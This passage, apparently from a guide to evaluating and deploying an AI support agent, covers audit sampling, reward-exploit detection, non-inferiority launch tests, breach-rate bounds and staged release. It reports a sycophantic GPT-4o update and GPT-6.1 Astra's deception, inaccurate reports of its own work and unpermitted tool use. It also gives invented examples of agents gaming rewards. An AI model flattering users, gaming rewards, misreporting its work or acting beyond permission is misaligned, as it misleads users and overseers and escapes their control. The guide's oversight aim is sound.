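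The company can still audit unsure episodes more often if every episode has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If it audits half the unsure episodes and a twentieth of the others, each audited unsure episode counts for 2 and each of the other audited episodes counts for 20. In the example, it would expect to find 30 errors in the unsure episodes it audits and 4.5 in the others. The weighted total is 30 × 2 + 4.5 × 20 = 150, which is the correct number of errors. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes how to choose these probabilities to get the most precise estimate from a fixed budget.

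Random selection also protects the result when the judge is bad. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated judges that were biased, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed together on about 8% of cases. Its intervals remained valid in every case because they rely on the random audits. The judges affect only how many labels the method needs. The intervals also remain valid if a team checks the results after every label and stops early. Ordinary 95% intervals don't, so a team that keeps auditing until the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

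### Three shares of the audit budget

The company could divide 300 monthly audits like this:

| Share (invented example) | Cases | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 150 audits | Random episodes from all live traffic | Unbiased error rates, and a chance of finding errors of any kind |
| 50 audits | Random episodes from the top tenth by total reward | Exploitable errors raise the reward |
| 100 audits, held in reserve | Random episodes from a new agent, or newly scored by a new grader | Old error rates may no longer apply |

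Auditing high-scoring episodes can uncover exploits much sooner than auditing at random. If an exploit occurs in 1% of all episodes and always puts them in the top tenth by score, 30 random audits have a 26% chance of including one, while 30 audits from the top tenth have a 96% chance.

It is normal for highly rated replies to be somewhat worse than their ratings, even without exploitation. In the pilot, single quality ratings had a reliability of 0.50. A reply rated 5 is 1.1 points above the average rating of 3.9. With an average true quality of 3.6, its expected true quality is 3.6 + 0.50 × 1.1, or about 4.2. If the panel gives such replies an average of 3.5, random error and the known bonus for fluency don't fully explain the gap between 5 and 3.5, and the company should read those replies closely.

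Targeted searches don't always find more errors than random ones. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared uniform sampling with a method that concentrates on prompts where earlier answers seemed wrong. With 270 responses each, the targeted method found 15 confirmed errors and uniform sampling found 17. If the company finds no more errors in its audits of high-scoring cases than in its random audits for several months, it should move the high-scoring audits back to random sampling.

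Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing each new version or period with 50 to 200 labels. They calibrated a cheap judge on one model's answers, then tested whether its average error stayed at zero on answers from four other models, with GPT-5 as the trusted source. Three models passed, but the fourth, which they had told to be unhelpful, failed because its calibrated scores were on average 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. After such a failure, they recommend recalibrating or not reporting an absolute score.

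This test can miss a subtle change. Suppose the judge's false-accept rate rises from 30% for the current version to 45% for the new one, as in the earlier example, where this reduced the apparent gain of 6.2 points to about 1. The judge's average error then changes by only about 3 points, and an audit of 200 random episodes would detect that change about one time in five. The company should record the interval from each audit, because "passed" could mean either that the judge is fine or that the audit was too small to detect a problem.

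### When a finding reopens a record or suspends a component

The company should decide in advance how to respond to each kind of audit finding, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to explain problems away.

| Finding (invented rules) | Record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Interval from a random audit excludes the recorded error rate | Reopen and recalibrate | Continue with the new rate |
| An error that isn't on the named list | Reopen and add it | Continue if it can't change a decision |
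| Bad behaviour earns at least as much reward as the good behaviour it replaces | Reopen | Suspend in training |
| Error rates differ between versions by enough to cancel the measured gain | Reopen | Suspend in the comparison |
| The check didn't run, or the company can't show that it ran | Reopen | Suspend everywhere |

Reopening a record should take little work, because some alarms will be false. If the company tests 12 error rates every month at the 5% level, it can expect about seven false alarms a year. The company can require stronger evidence before suspending a component from a comparison. Landesberg and Narayan, for example, divide the 5% by the number of models they test.

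During training, though, waiting for certainty gives the agent time to learn the exploit. The judge accepted 11 of 12 late identity checks, so its true acceptance rate for them could be anywhere from 65% to 99%. It accepts 90% of timely checks when it looks only for this step (the 5% false-reject rate applies to its verdict on all the steps together). Because 90% falls within that range, the company can't be sure that late checks earn as much as timely ones. But a pause delays training by a few days, while an agent that has learned to check too late may need retraining.

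When the company suspends a reward component during training, it should normally pause the run. If it only sets the weight for quality to zero and keeps rewarding short handling times, the agent will learn to sacrifice quality for speed. If training can't stop, the company should at least reduce the weights on the goals that compete with the suspended one.

The last rule in the table covers a failure that may not show up in the results. When Alzahrani disabled the runtime check in the simulated investment agent, outcomes didn't visibly change. The company's log should therefore show, for every episode, that the check ran and which version was used.

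A suspended component also needs a rule for when it can return. Alzahrani gives each claim one of four verdicts: supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated. Nobody may use an unsupported claim to choose between systems, and an unresolved claim needs more evidence before anyone relies on it. By this standard, the judge returns to training when the company has tested the repaired version on enough late identity checks to show that it rejects them. The next 20 audits wouldn't be enough if they happened to contain no late checks.

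## Deciding whether to deploy

After finishing its audits, the invented company must decide whether to launch the new version or keep the current one. Suppose the managers set the requirements before a randomised trial, and the trial gives the results below.

| Component (invented example) | Change in the new version | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved tickets | +2.0 points (±1.1) | Must improve | Met |
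| Quality | −0.10 (±0.15) | Loss of less than 0.20 | Not shown |
| Policy steps followed | +3.0 points (±5.7) | Loss of less than 5 points | Met |
| Handling time | 3.0 minutes faster (±0.2) | Less than 1 minute slower | Met |
| Customers still active after 90 days (matured tickets) | +0.5 points (±2.0) | Loss of less than 1 point | Not shown |
| Serious breaches | None in 300 reviews | At most 0.5% of tickets | Not shown |

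### Three rules for the same results

If the company launches the version with the higher total score, it will launch the new one. With the managers' weights, the changes in the first five components total +0.145, as calculated earlier. If the component errors are independent, the interval around this total is ±0.23. For a company with no expectation either way before the trial, that leaves about an 11% chance that the new version is worse overall.

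If every component has to meet its own requirement, the company doesn't launch yet, because three of the six results are too uncertain to count as met. The new version hasn't failed any requirement outright.

The company could also estimate the cost of each kind of mistake and choose the option with the highest expected value. With an 11% chance that launching is wrong, the company should wait only if a wrong launch would cost more than about eight times as much as a wrong delay. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) uses the same cost ratio to explain when a company should set strict thresholds.

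That calculation leaves out serious breaches, which have no weight in the total. Suppose the improvements are worth $30,000 a month, the company handles 20,000 tickets a month, each breach costs $1,000, and the current version causes breaches in 0.1% of tickets. Thirty extra breaches a month would cancel the gain, so the new version is worth launching only if its breach rate is below 0.25%. The expected value depends mostly on this rate, which is also the company's least certain estimate. A version with a rate of exactly 0.25% would get through 300 reviews without a breach 47% of the time.

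Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain why the music-streaming company Spotify uses separate tests rather than a total score. (An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product.) A good total score requires long research and broad agreement within the company, and its results can be hard for experimenters to interpret. It also usually leaves out the metrics that guard against harm to users. The researchers consider decision theory, the mathematics behind the expected-value rule, comprehensive but too difficult for many independent teams to apply. These practical objections carry less weight for a company making one large decision about one agent.

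### How much loss to tolerate

The requirements for quality, policy steps, handling time and retention are non-inferiority tests. For each one, the company states a margin, the largest loss it would tolerate, and the new version passes if the interval includes no loss larger than that. The quality interval runs from −0.25 to +0.05 and the margin is 0.20, so the new version doesn't pass, although its quality may not have fallen at all.

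The absence of a significant decline is not enough to justify accepting a component. With ratings of only 20 episodes, almost no decline would be significant, so a careless trial would be the easiest to pass. Careful measurement makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass because it narrows the interval.

The margin determines how much data the company needs. If quality is truly unchanged, the new version has about a 73% chance of passing with 300 rated episodes per version. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 470 episodes per version. Halving the margin to 0.10 quadruples that number to about 1,900.

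Small tolerated losses can add up. If five successive versions each lose 0.15 points of quality, each could pass when compared with the previous one, even though quality falls by 0.75 points in total. The company should therefore also compare new versions with a fixed older one from time to time.

Schultzberg and colleagues divide Spotify's metrics into success metrics, which should improve, guardrail metrics, which have a non-inferiority margin, and deterioration metrics, which Spotify only watches for declines. In their example, a change should increase the minutes of music played without reducing podcast minutes too much or causing more crashes. Spotify launches a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes, no metric gets significantly worse, and tests of the experiment itself, such as comparing group sizes, find no problems.

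The ban on significant declines partly conflicts with the margins. A very large trial might find that quality fell by 0.05 ± 0.03. This decline is well within the margin of 0.20 but is significant, so the company would not launch the change. A company that would accept a loss of 0.20 should drop the ban for that component.

### When every component must pass

Running many tests usually increases the chance of a false alarm, and statisticians correct for this by making each test stricter. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that if every guardrail must pass, a company doesn't need this correction to prevent wrongful approval. If the new version really loses more than 0.20 points of quality, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the quality test, and having to pass five other tests can't increase its chance of approval.

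Success metrics need the correction for multiple comparisons if an improvement in any one of them is enough to deploy. With eight independent metrics and no true effect on any of them, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement at the 5% level is 34%. Spotify therefore divides the 5% by the number of success metrics. The invented company requires an improvement only in resolved tickets, so it doesn't need the correction.

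The original proof is enough to justify leaving guardrails uncorrected, since it limits the chance of wrongly passing each guardrail separately. Schultzberg also argues that if a change truly improves a success metric, launching it is correct even if it wrongly passed a guardrail. This is less convincing, because a version that resolves more tickets but leaks customers' data should not launch.

A company that requires every component to pass will reject some good versions. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 0.9⁶ = 53% chance of passing all six. With ten guardrails and an 80% chance of passing each, Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that fewer than 11% of good versions pass them all. If errors in the tests tend to occur together, the chance of passing every test is higher, up to 90% in the six-test example.

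The remedy is to plan a larger trial. To approve a good version at least 90% of the time, the company divides the 10% risk of rejection equally among the six tests, so each test needs a 98.3% chance of passing. For the components tested with averages, this takes about 60% more data than a 90% chance would. If the company can't collect that much data, it can use fewer tests or wider margins, but it should choose them before it knows which component is likely to fail.

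### Breaches that reviewers rarely see

If a share p of tickets contains a breach, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out values of p for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves an upper bound of about 3/n. With 300 clean reviews, the upper bound is 1.0%, twice the limit of 0.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 clean reviews.

Reviewers also miss breaches. If they catch 80%, the company needs about 750 clean reviews. To estimate the catch rate, it can secretly add 50 replies with known breaches to the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers find 40, the interval for the catch rate runs from 67% to 89%, and at the lower end the company would need about 900 clean reviews. Reviewers don't read the ticket notes, so they catch none of the personal data copied there, and no number of reviews is enough for those breaches.

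Demanding no breaches at all is also hard on good versions. The table shows three plans that each limit the chance of approving a version at the 0.5% limit to about 5%, assuming that reviewers catch everything:

| Random reviews | Breaches allowed | Chance that a version with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 55% |
| 950 | 1 | 75% |
| 1,550 | 3 | 93% |

The company must choose a sampling plan before the reviews begin. If it finds a breach after 600 reviews and then extends the sample to 950, it gives a bad version a second chance to pass.

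Some limits are too low to confirm with any sample of reviews. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that by observation alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. A company that needs a very low breach rate has to prevent breaches by design, for example by giving the agent access only to the records of the customer it is serving.

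### The best of ten versions

Suppose the company trained ten equally good versions, measured each one's resolution rate with a standard error of 3 points, and picked the version with the highest rate. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the chosen version looks about 4.6 points better than it is. The bias would be 1.7 points with two versions and 7.5 with a hundred. Choosing the best checkpoint from a single training run creates the same kind of bias.

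Picking the best version is still worthwhile if the versions' true rates differ. If those rates also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the version with the best measured rate looks 6.5 points better than the average version, and about half of that gap is real.

The company can avoid this bias by choosing the winner on one set of tickets, then measuring it again, alongside the current version, on tickets it didn't use to choose. It should base the launch decision only on the new measurement. If it measures all ten candidates again and picks the best result, the bias returns.

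Repeated attempts to pass a test also make it more likely that a faulty version will pass. A version just beyond the quality margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the team submits ten slightly different versions with the same fault and tests each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

A significance threshold can exaggerate the measured gain even when only one version is tested. Schultzberg compares two measured gains of 4.5%, one with an interval from 4.1% to 4.9% and the other from 0.1% to 9.0%. With the wider interval, only a measured gain of at least 4.45% would be significant. If the true gain were 1%, any significant gain would overstate it more than fourfold.

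### A launch that OpenAI reversed

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

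The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

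None of the three rules would have prevented this launch by itself, because they all depend on which components a company measures. Users' approval was also a poor substitute for the missing test, since sycophancy is a way of winning approval. The testers' doubts were the only independent evidence. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such doubts even when user tests look good, and to testing for sycophancy before deployment.

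In hindsight, the testers were right. But experts may have similar doubts about many updates that turn out well, and one bad launch can't show how often this happens. The invented company could respond to a vague doubt with a short, targeted test instead of automatically vetoing the update. For example, it could give both versions 200 tickets in which the customer is wrong and count how often each agrees with the customer.

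### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did too poorly in tests of alignment (how well a system does what people want it to do), according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The report, based on an interview that OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain gave to the Wall Street Journal, says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

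Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was also less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks. But an agent that never gives up may also ignore a restriction. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

If the model were judged by a total score, greater persistence could have offset more deception. OpenAI didn't accept that tradeoff, so its decision resembles testing each component separately. It isn't clear whether the company had set a margin in advance. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name.

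The choice of comparison model also matters. OpenAI had described GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse at this than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That gives a rough idea of how much time OpenAI lost by being cautious, but not of what would have happened if it had released GPT-6.1.

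### When waiting does harm

A company can require the lower bound of each interval to be acceptable before it launches a new version. One good argument for this is that many errors favour the new version, because the team selected it for its high scores and training may have taught it to exploit the measures. Another is that the company can't take back a leaked address, even if it restores the old version within a day.

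The argument against waiting is that the current version also does harm in the meantime. At the error rates given earlier for T-Tech, the old bot made a consultation error in about 166 more of every 1,000 interactions than the new agent would have. A rule that counts only the harm from launching would leave out these errors.

Strict lower bounds also let a single unmeasured component block deployment. If the company knows nothing about how often its agent copies birth dates into the notes, the interval covers every possible rate and no version can pass. The team would soon learn to leave such components off the list, which would make the records misleading. The rule is also inconsistent, because it blocks new versions while the current one stays in use, even though nobody has checked that version's notes either.

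The company can apply different standards of evidence to different harms. It can't undo a serious breach, so it is worth delaying deployment to get a lower bound on safety. For handling time, the best estimate is enough, since a mistake wastes a few minutes and the company can correct it. When a serious harm is possible but unmeasured, the company can limit how many customers the new version serves until it has a measurement.

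### Staged release

A staged release gives the new version a small share of the work and increases that share as evidence accumulates. Each stage provides information about the new version, but the new version could harm the customers in that stage.

The company can gather some evidence without putting customers at risk by having the new version draft replies to real tickets but not send them. Reviewers can then look for breaches in the drafts. This won't show how customers react, and it can miss mistakes that the agent would make later in a conversation.

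The company can size the first live stage from the upper bound on the breach rate. After 300 clean reviews with an 80% catch rate, the bound is 1.25%. If the managers would accept an average of 10 breaches at this worst-case rate, the first stage can have 10/0.0125 = 800 tickets. A full launch at the same rate would cause about 250 breaches a month.

Suppose reviewers then check all 800 tickets and again find no breaches. The company now has 1,100 clean reviews and an upper bound of 0.34% on the breach rate, which is below the 0.5% limit. With the same tolerance of 10 breaches, the next stage can include about 2,900 tickets.

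The company needs to plan how often it will check the results. If it tests six components every week for four weeks at the 5% level and stops the release after any significant decline, a harmless version has a 71% chance of being stopped, assuming the 24 tests are independent. Schultzberg notes that decisions to abort need a correction across all metrics, while the guardrail tests for approval do not. Spotify mostly uses group sequential tests, which spread the permitted risk of error over a series of planned checks.

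OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and developers access within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Choosing trusted users limits misuse, but their experience may not be typical. The invented company wants to learn about all its customers, so it should assign tickets to the new version at random.

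A staged release helps only if the company measures the right things at each stage. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small group of users and launched it partly because they liked it. The invented company should have people read a random sample of conversations from every stage, in addition to checking its six reward components.

The stages will probably end before the company knows how many customers stay for 90 days. It can launch more widely and still keep a random tenth of tickets on the current version until those results are in. Otherwise, it would have no comparison group from the same period.
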